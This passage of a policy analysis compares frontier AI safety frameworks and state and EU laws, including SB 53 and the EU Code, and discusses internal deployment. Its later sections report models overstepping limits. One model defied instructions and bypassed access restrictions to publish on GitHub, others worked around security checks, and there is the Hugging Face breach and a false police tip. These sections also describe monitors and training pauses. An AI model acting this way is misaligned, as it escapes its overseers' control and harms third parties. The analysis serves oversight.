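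Withdrawing one of the five models would not help much, because its 2,000 customers could switch to a competitor. Each developer could truthfully say that its own model made almost no difference, even though the five together supplied all the AI that replaced the workers.

A developer could still test whether its model can do a whole job more cheaply than a person, which is one link in the chain. If it cannot, that model does not start the chain. If it can, the developer also needs to know facts that lie outside the model: how many firms will buy it, whether the former staff can find other work and how the government taxes profits. For example, wages might not fall at all if all the former staff find new jobs.

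### Google DeepMind's reasons for setting structural risk aside

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent AI from severely harming humanity. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems that are at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

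They count a harm as structural if it arises from the interactions of several people, organizations or AI systems, and nobody could have prevented it just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. This is close to the test from 2019, and Allan Dafoe is an author of both works. Their examples include a gradual loss of human control, growing inequality and dictatorships that AI makes harder to remove. They classify bias against minority loan applicants as misalignment rather than structural harm, so their reasons for setting structural risks aside do not apply to this bias, which is one of the main harms Raman and colleagues want to add.

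Shah and colleagues give two main reasons for the exclusion. The category is very large, and each risk in it often needs its own approach. Structural risks are also much harder for a developer to address, because solving them often requires new norms or institutions. They add that deciding what would count as a solution may first require a broad political discussion.

They call the structural problems "serious" and leave them to future work, without arguing that the risks are small or unlikely. They do make that kind of argument about mistakes, which they leave out largely because they think severe harm from a mistake is much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. This division of labour is sensible for a technical research plan, but it would be a weaker reason for leaving structural effects out of a company's whole framework, which also covers decisions about what to release and what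 to tell the public.

According to the paper, researchers can assess misalignment by examining the model itself, at least for specific inputs, but to assess misuse, mistakes and structural risks they have to look at how and where people use it. Developers still test for misuse by looking for the abilities that a plausible attacker would need. The need for outside information makes structural risk harder to assess, but developers already accept the same difficulty when they assess the risk of biological weapons.

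The two sides disagree most about timing. In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues describe structural risks as having causes that unfold slowly enough that, in principle, people have plenty of time to counteract them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that time helps only people who still have the power to act, and that in their scenario people lose that power gradually. Some of the plan's own assumptions also make the slow timetable less certain. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and that automated research will then speed up progress so much that people have very little time to notice problems and react. If AI changes that quickly, the economy and government could also change faster than usual.

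The researchers expect their technical work to help with structural risks. For example, a government might require AI advisers to give voters a balanced account of each candidate. "Balanced" is a vague instruction, so the law would work only if developers knew how to train a model to follow vague instructions reliably.

### Who should judge

Three further arguments favour leaving structural harm to someone other than the developers. First, no developer controls the outcome alone, as the five suppliers show. Second, causes are hard to attribute. A clerk may lose her job because of a model, a recession, foreign competition or a bad manager, and often several of these contribute. Third, the choice between cheaper services and secure jobs is political. A company that held back a useful product because it disliked the likely effect on an election would be exercising considerable political power.

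The last argument is the best of the three, and advocates of a wider scope largely accept it. Raman and colleagues propose that researchers and civil society evaluate how severe societal harms are, governments decide how much harm is acceptable, and developers make sure their models stay within those limits. They cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe likewise thought that coordinated changes in behaviour were often the most effective response to structural risk, and sometimes the only one.

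Governments are not neutral judges, though. In the invented example, the government ends up with the same revenue and less need to please its citizens, so it may see no problem. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI for their own reasons, including competition with other countries and closer control over officials. The public therefore has reason to want its own information about AI's effects on jobs and institutions, and developers hold some of it.

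### Anthropic's partial inclusion

Anthropic's threshold for automated research partly addresses structural harm, because it covers progress fast enough to upset the global balance of power. One country or company could upset that balance by getting new technology long before the others, even without an attack or a model that disobeys.

For now, the company tests only for automated AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress reaches at least double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

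"Double" means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, so a model's effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

The first of these situations concerns whether AI can replace workers in one occupation. A developer could ask the same question about accountants, translators or civil servants, and the answers would cover the link in the invented example that it can test. The second situation offers a way to handle attribution, because Anthropic requires only that automation plausibly contributed a lot to the faster progress, not proof that it was the cause. A similar standard could work for employment.

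The threshold has been hard to define. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July 2026. The July revision addressed the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level because something else slows it down. The company decided that this would not count, since the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. If a company has this much trouble measuring its own field, it would have more trouble with energy or weapons development, and even more with democracy.

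The safeguards Anthropic recommends at this threshold also leave out part of the danger. They are meant to protect against users who want to cause a catastrophe, theft of model weights, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and models with dangerous goals. The controls on insiders would make it harder for a few people to seize power through the company, but none of the safeguards addresses a shift in the balance of power caused by lawful customers using the model as intended.

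### The argument from other developers' conduct

Anthropic also gives a structural reason for promising less than it used to. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The present policy separates what the company plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasons that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

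This reasoning was not entirely new. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that someone involved in the policy wrote in a personal capacity, points out that earlier versions had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI, which researches AI governance, thinks it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments a company won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, the policy would have worsened the race it was written in response to.

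The argument shows that one firm cannot promise a particular level of risk for the world, but that is not a reason to avoid studying the risk. Anthropic responds to this problem by requiring itself to do more analysis. Suppose the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because competitors' models would create much of that risk anyway. Its Risk Report must then compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

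The same procedure would suit job displacement or a loss of democratic influence, where the total harm also depends on many companies. In the policy, Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds little to the risk from the industry as a whole. This guards against the excuse available to the five suppliers in the invented example.

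Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports assessing structural effects but counts against one company promising to keep them below a fixed level. A developer could reasonably object that the assessment would take staff away from more urgent dangers. A company assessing its own model also has a commercial reason to describe lost jobs as higher productivity. GovAI notes that Risk Reports still rely largely on what the company reports about itself, so outsiders would need their own data to check such an assessment.

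### What developers could measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of human influence over the economy, culture and politics. They do not say who should collect the data for each measure, but developers could clearly get some of it more easily than anyone else.

| Measure | Who could most easily collect it |
| --- | --- |
| Share of national income that goes to AI, separate from labour and capital | National statistics offices |
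| Share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes | The companies using AI |
| Money that AI systems spend without supervision | The companies using AI, with help from developers |
| Share of popular content that people mostly create | Publishers and online platforms |
| Models' ability to affect emotions, write persuasively or create ideologies | AI developers |
| Use of AI in lawmaking, courts and security forces | Governments |

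Only one of these is a test that a developer could run on a model before release, because the others require information about how people use models afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues also want closer monitoring of models in use, including their influence on users. A developer could add figures on which occupations use its models and how often the models complete a task without a person checking the result. Combined with public data on wages and employment, these figures could show whether firms are using AI mostly to help their staff or to replace them.

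Nobody yet knows what level of any of these measures should cause alarm, so a fixed trigger would be arbitrary for now. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points as an open research question, along with how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that takes away their influence. At most, a framework could sensibly require the developer to collect the figures, publish them regularly and explain any large change, including changes the developer did not cause alone.

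## What California, New York and the European Union require frameworks to cover

Until recently, AI developers decided for themselves which harms their frameworks covered. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws on how the largest developers manage catastrophic risk, and the European Union has its own rules. California's law focuses on sudden disasters, as most company frameworks do, but sets a far lower threshold than they do. The EU also tells developers to look for risks to fundamental rights and to society, though it leaves much of the judgement to the developers.

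### How California defines catastrophic risk

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required safety tests, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He then convened a working group to draw up a new approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In September 2025 he signed the resulting law, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

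California's SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting the developer's own later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" therefore determines what the framework has to cover.

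The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or its storage, use or deployment of the model, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

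- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The list of conduct excludes as much as the numerical thresholds do. The 5,000 deaths in the earlier example, caused over three years by a chatbot's slightly wrong advice about medicines, would not count because they did not come from a single incident. Even if one bad answer, repeated across the internet, killed 100 people in a day, it would probably still fall outside the definition, because bad medical advice is not on the list.

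The words about human oversight also affect which attacks the second item covers. If a criminal gives a model one goal and leaves it to attack a hospital network, the attack fits, but it may not if the criminal directs each step, even though the damage is the same. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the new laws, is broader because it covers models that make cyberattacks much easier for malicious people, whether or not anyone supervises the model.

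SB 53 then excludes three kinds of risk from the definition. The first is risk from information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer need not count a model's ability to repeat instructions found in a textbook, but must count it if the only other source is a rival's AI model. Developers therefore cannot excuse a new model on the grounds that a previously released model provides the same information.

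Lawful federal government activity is also exempt, however many people it harms. Harm from a model combined with other software is exempt too if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

A separate clause excludes falls in share prices. If a model's failure destroyed $200 million worth of equipment and reduced the owner's market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count. Business lost during a power cut may not count either, because the law refers to property. This could matter a great deal for the hypothetical attack on power networks, since lost business might make up much of its $15 billion cost.

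From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions determine who must write a framework. The law does not require the state to review the definition of catastrophic risk, and therefore the harms a framework covers.

### What a developer must do about those risks

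California requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. The law doesn't specify where the thresholds should lie or how effective the safeguards must be. Moses points out that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. That is a small sum for developers of this size, and violations may be hard to find. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

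SB 53 also applies to models that a company uses only internally. The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must review its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

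Developers have to publish a transparency report only when they make a new or substantially modified model available to others. The summaries they send the state about risks from internal use are exempt from California's public records law, because the legislature feared that the details could threaten public safety. A developer could therefore run a powerful model in-house for months without publishing a report on it.

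The law requires developers to report some incidents that are too small to count as catastrophic risks. If a model escapes its developer's control and injures one person, the developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Property damage alone must be reported only if it exceeds $1 billion in a single incident. In the earlier example, an agent working inside a company destroyed $30 million worth of a supplier's records. The company would have to report this only if the agent had deceived it to get past its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

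### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). By then she had agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

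The amendments replaced much of New York's text with California's. The original covered a model only if its training passed 10^26 operations and used more than $100 million worth of computing. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final version uses California's test instead. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. The law firm Fisher Phillips writes in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* that the act focuses on catastrophic harm, while most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

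A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the state's act, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. New York could therefore make its requirements more specific, within the limits of the act, without passing another law.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace of change is a good reason not to fix safeguards in law, but a less convincing reason to keep the list of harms short, since a state could require companies to publish what they know about discrimination or job losses without prescribing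 any remedy.

### The European Union's two-part method

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products that other companies build on them. The impact may come from a model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

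The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary. Its chapter on safety and security has a two-part method for deciding which risks to assess.

In the first part, a developer must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
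- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

In the second part, the developer searches for other systemic risks. It lists the risks its model might pose under the act's five headings, using what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents. It then examines the nature and source of each risk and decides which are systemic. It must also assess any systemic risks it finds.

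On paper, the EU Code's search for risks could cover several harms that California leaves out. One example is the hypothetical chatbot that encouraged several dozen users to harm themselves over a year. California excludes this harm because it didn't happen in a single incident and the chatbot's behavior isn't on the state's list of conduct. A developer following the EU Code would have to consider it as a possible risk to public health.

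The developer could still exclude the harm by deciding that it isn't systemic. It might argue that older and weaker chatbots also encourage self-harm, so the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models. An opponent could reply that people trust a more capable chatbot more and talk to it for longer. Under the Code, the developer decides this question first, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

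So far, the search for other risks seems to have added little to the four categories that the Code makes compulsory. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of its framework under the Code, describes a broad process for identifying risks, which draws on the company's own research, outside experts and bodies such as the European Commission. The process ends with the same four categories. OpenAI has no separate category for discrimination, privacy, employment or mental health.

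This is the public summary of only one company's framework. OpenAI may have considered other risks in the fuller version or in the reports on individual models that the Code requires developers to give the EU's AI Office. But the summary doesn't explain why no other risk qualified, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI examined discrimination and decided it didn't qualify, or never examined it closely.

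The compulsory list of risks has had a clearer effect than the general instruction to search for risks, which has not visibly added any. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its document for regulators covers harmful manipulation because the rules name it. The document's examples include election interference and damage to democratic processes.

### Two sets of documents

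When it published the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents differ in several ways.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy | Compliance with California's law and the EU Code |
| Severity | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident |
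| Main risk areas | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyberattack; manipulation; loss of control |
| Models | No fixed legal limit on computing power | Models that meet the legal definitions |

Each document covers cases that the other doesn't. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property would be large enough for the Frontier Governance Framework but far too small for the Preparedness Framework. A dangerous model trained with unusually little computing power could fall under the Preparedness Framework alone.

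OpenAI's summary of the severity threshold also differs from California's law. OpenAI refers to "greater than 50 fatalities", while SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths. A chemical attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would pass California's threshold but not the figure OpenAI gives.

This is probably loose drafting. OpenAI introduces the figure with "including", so other severe harms can qualify, and it says elsewhere that the document covers catastrophic risks as California defines them. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* also shortens the definition to "more than fifty deaths". A court would apply the law's wording regardless. But if OpenAI's staff designed their tests around the shorter version, they could overlook attacks that injure many people and kill few.

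The difference on internal use may be more important. SB 53 requires a framework to address any catastrophic risk from internal use, and gives evasion of oversight as one example. OpenAI applies its document to models it has released, and to internal models only "in some cases", for risks from evasion of oversight. If an employee used an unfiltered internal model to plan a biological attack, and the model followed instructions, the law's wording would cover that risk, but OpenAI's description of its scope does not clearly do so. OpenAI's other policies may cover it.

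Anthropic divides its documents in a similar way. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what the company considers best practice. In a footnote to the policy, the company declines to adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk and says it addresses SB 53 elsewhere. It does so in its Frontier Compliance Framework.

A reasonable argument for this separation is that a company can revise its own policy as it learns, and can aim higher than the law without fitting every idea into legal definitions. The separation also affects which promises are enforceable. California can fine a company for breaking its framework, and OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as the one that counts under that rule. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework would not, by itself, violate the rule.

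SB 53 also places some limits on what developers can say in the voluntary documents. It forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General might have a case against a company whose voluntary policy claimed a safeguard that did not exist, but would find it harder to bring one against a company that sincerely announced a goal and later dropped it.

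### Proposals to go further

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examine how California should put SB 53 into practice. They see the law as a way to gather evidence. Under it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and government bodies check the companies' claims. They argue that this is better than regulating too early, with rules that turn out not to work, or waiting until serious harm occurs.

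Several early decisions will determine whether the law achieves this, including which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and want California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. These measures would produce better evidence about catastrophic risks, but they would not by themselves extend frameworks to cover discrimination or job losses.

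California's government has since proposed stronger controls. In September 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations, citing apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and AI agents that defeated security protocols. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented the results on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

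These powers would make the rules stricter and extend the state's oversight to more stages of a model's life, but they still mostly address catastrophic harms. California has other laws on companion chatbots, privacy, deepfakes, fraud and workers. Developers likewise leave smaller harms to other policies, but a state law can make those policies enforceable from outside the company. Whether California's other laws cover the remaining harms depends on what each one requires; a privacy law, for instance, would do little about job losses.

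Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California's experience could provide useful evidence for federal policy, but definitions may be a serious obstacle to any federal law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments and companies broadly agree on the outline of frontier AI regulation but still disagree over key terms and scope. It warns that such details have held up legislation before.

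Britain has no frontier AI law. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, identifies ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety. The first is that nobody has defined which harms are acceptable and where the risk thresholds should be. The committee wants the government to start by making these decisions, with advice from researchers and accountability to Parliament. Raman and colleagues proposed much the same division of responsibility for societal harms.

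The committee also suggests a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, along with a set of digital rights. A general duty could cover harms that no one had thought to list. But developers would find it harder to know in advance whether they had done enough, unless Parliament or a regulator explained what level of harm was acceptable.

Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, starts from harms that people already suffer. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) focuses on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, with examples including sexualized deepfakes of women and girls, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. The committee objects that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, even when those users are less able to find or prevent the problem.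 It wants whoever can best prevent a harm to be responsible for it. For a flaw in the model itself, that will often be the developer, whether or not the harm is severe enough for a safety framework to cover.

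## Internal deployment and whether the risk begins before release

A developer's staff often use a new model long before the public can, and some models are never released. A framework that requires safeguards only at release does little about the risks from this internal use, however capable the models are.

### Why early frameworks focused on release

The first frameworks addressed the period before release. METR's 2023 proposal covered internal users, and OpenAI's framework of December 2023 could limit development as well as deployment, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. METR also found that developers typically tested models during training, before deployment and after it. But most safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, became compulsory only when a company offered a model to outsiders.

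This made sense if few people used the model before release. If one person in 100,000 would use a chatbot to plan a serious attack, a public service with 500 million users would have about 5,000 such people, while a company with 5,000 employees would probably have none. The company also interviews employees before hiring them and can restrict their access or dismiss them, whereas a customer may be anonymous.

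In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' "own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. It said that even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, but it expected this to change soon. By December, the company was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a "high" risk, according to a Bloomberg report (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*).

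### The case for starting earlier

In its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related behaviour, made the fullest case for addressing risks before release. The report argues that the most capable models are the ones inside AI companies, where they have the widest access and help to build their successors.

OpenAI's account of its own practices supports much of this. Its researchers work with models that have not finished the safety training and reviews required for release, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A laboratory can therefore hold a model that is more capable than any it has released but has had less safety training and review. When OpenAI lets staff use a model for everyday work, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source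 code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes the move to everyday staff use as a major change in risk.

Even a small number of users can now generate a large amount of activity. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. If each agent in a group that size took 500 actions a day, and one action in a million was harmful, the group would take about five harmful actions a day. Nobody could check all five million daily actions by hand, and the harmful ones would occur however trustworthy the researcher who started the job was.

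The argument about successors is that a model could cause harm that outlasts it, because developers use existing models to write training data for new ones and to grade their answers. If a grading model gave high marks to code that hid its errors, the next model could learn to hide errors and keep doing so after the company retired the grader. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including data generation and grading, so that they can undo the effects, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

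Apollo worries about two outcomes. In one, a misaligned model working on AI research influences later models until the company loses control of them. In the other, a small group uses a lead in AI that outsiders cannot see to gain power over everyone else. Both scenarios are forecasts, and how easily a fault would pass from one generation of models to the next is uncertain. The claims about capability and access are much better supported, because developers' own descriptions of their internal models now match them.

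### How the internal-use clauses grew

Anthropic's 2023 policy already covered misuse by insiders and models escaping during internal use. OpenAI's 2025 framework was narrower, and its safeguards table treats the three Tracked Categories differently at the High capability level.

| Category at the High level | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
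| Biological and chemical | Required | Before external deployment | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Required | None listed | None listed |

Cybersecurity is the only category with a safeguard tied to internal deployment. OpenAI had good reason to single it out, because a model that could hack and act alone for long periods might get past the company's isolation and monitoring, making every other risk harder to control. The table does not define "large-scale".

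The row for self-improvement is harder to justify. A model that speeds up AI research does so mainly inside the company that owns it, so one would most expect internal safeguards in this category. OpenAI instead treats the High level as a milestone by which it should have invested heavily in safety to prepare for the Critical level, where every category requires safeguards during development.

Google DeepMind already reviewed a safety case before releasing a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels. In September 2025, it committed to do the same before large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Its internal safeguards and OpenAI's therefore applied to different capabilities, and each company left out the capability the other covered.

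OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks from models evading oversight. This is among the least developed parts of the framework. These risks belong to the loss-of-control category, where OpenAI calls its risk tiers "exploratory", except those for self-improvement.

Under Anthropic's current policy, its public Risk Reports cover models the company uses internally as well as those it has released. However, regular reports appear only every three to six months, and a company can use a new model extensively in that time.

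### Failures before release in 2026

The most serious known case was the Hugging Face breach in early July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, but nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release did most of the damage. OpenAI began handling the breach as a security incident on 5 July and later called it a "warning shot". The AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research produced their own reports on it.

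No customer could use the model and no employee misused it, so having only a few trusted users did not protect Hugging Face. The 2025 clause on large-scale internal deployment may not have applied, because this was a test. OpenAI had been monitoring some work before release but had concentrated on staff use and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest. OpenAI acknowledged in August that this monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools.

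OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes another set of failures. They involved a model that could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff had access to it, under monitoring, and it behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed.

During one internal evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which asked for results on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on external access, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The result was useful and did no obvious harm, but an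 unreleased model had published it against instructions, and the company could not take it back.

In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. It worked around a security check to do so and told the user it was doing this. OpenAI concluded that a monitor that judges one action at a time can miss a plan whose individual steps all look acceptable.

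OpenAI suspended access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on the company's network without a good reason.

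OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks. The replay is encouraging, but it used failures the company already knew about, so it provides little evidence of how the monitor would perform on unfamiliar ones.

#### OpenAI's two training pauses

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and checked which runs could safely resume. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the breach and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. It also said Astra had no part in the breach.

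The second pause followed a smaller failure. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's report, as cited by 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

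Detection had improved greatly since July, when no monitoring was running on the model that escaped. The response was slower. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause activity that likely violated a critical security boundary if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If that rule applied to this alert, the job ran for much longer than it should have.

#### Anthropic's disclosure

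On 9 October, Anthropic reported similar problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

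In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The site marked the tip as spam, but Fortune reported that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 is a small, not especially powerful model that the public had been able to use since 2025, so part of the danger must come from how a company sets up its own tests, whether or not the model has been released.

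These incidents show that a model can affect outsiders before release. Several began during training or testing, before any ordinary use by staff, so a rule that took effect at internal deployment would have come too late for the Hugging Face breach. None of the incidents came close to the thousands of deaths that OpenAI's severity threshold requires, and they are poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. They also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the public knows only about cases that companies found and chose to disclose.

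### Safety cases for training

During the second pause, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training. They would require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue, although OpenAI accepts that a safety case for an AI model cannot yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

The process has several steps, which 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

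1. The training team argues that the run is safe, with evidence on how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
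4. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

A team that claims its agents cannot reach the internet during a particular run would have to show how the barriers work and how hard people had tried to break them. The dissenting reviewer might point out that the team had tested the barriers only against a weaker model. A similar mistake mattered in July, when OpenAI underestimated its own model. A training team working to a deadline may not be the best group to spot this kind of mistake.

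The guidelines also call for developers to keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions during training, evaluation and internal deployment. After a serious failure, the company should investigate the cause, notify any affected third parties as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends. Leaders responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

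Everyone with a veto works for the company. An executive who stops an expensive run may delay a product and anger colleagues, so people with a veto may not use it. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by giving internal oversight bodies access to the safety case and auditors enough access to check whether it holds. OpenAI described the guidelines as early and said it was still putting them into practice. They do not amend its Preparedness Framework.

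### Three stages with separate safeguards

日本時事新聞 reports that on 18 November, OpenAI set out how it manages a model from training to release. The company divides this period into three stages and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Training and testing in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
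| Internal deployment | Staff do ordinary work with it | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organizations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigations |

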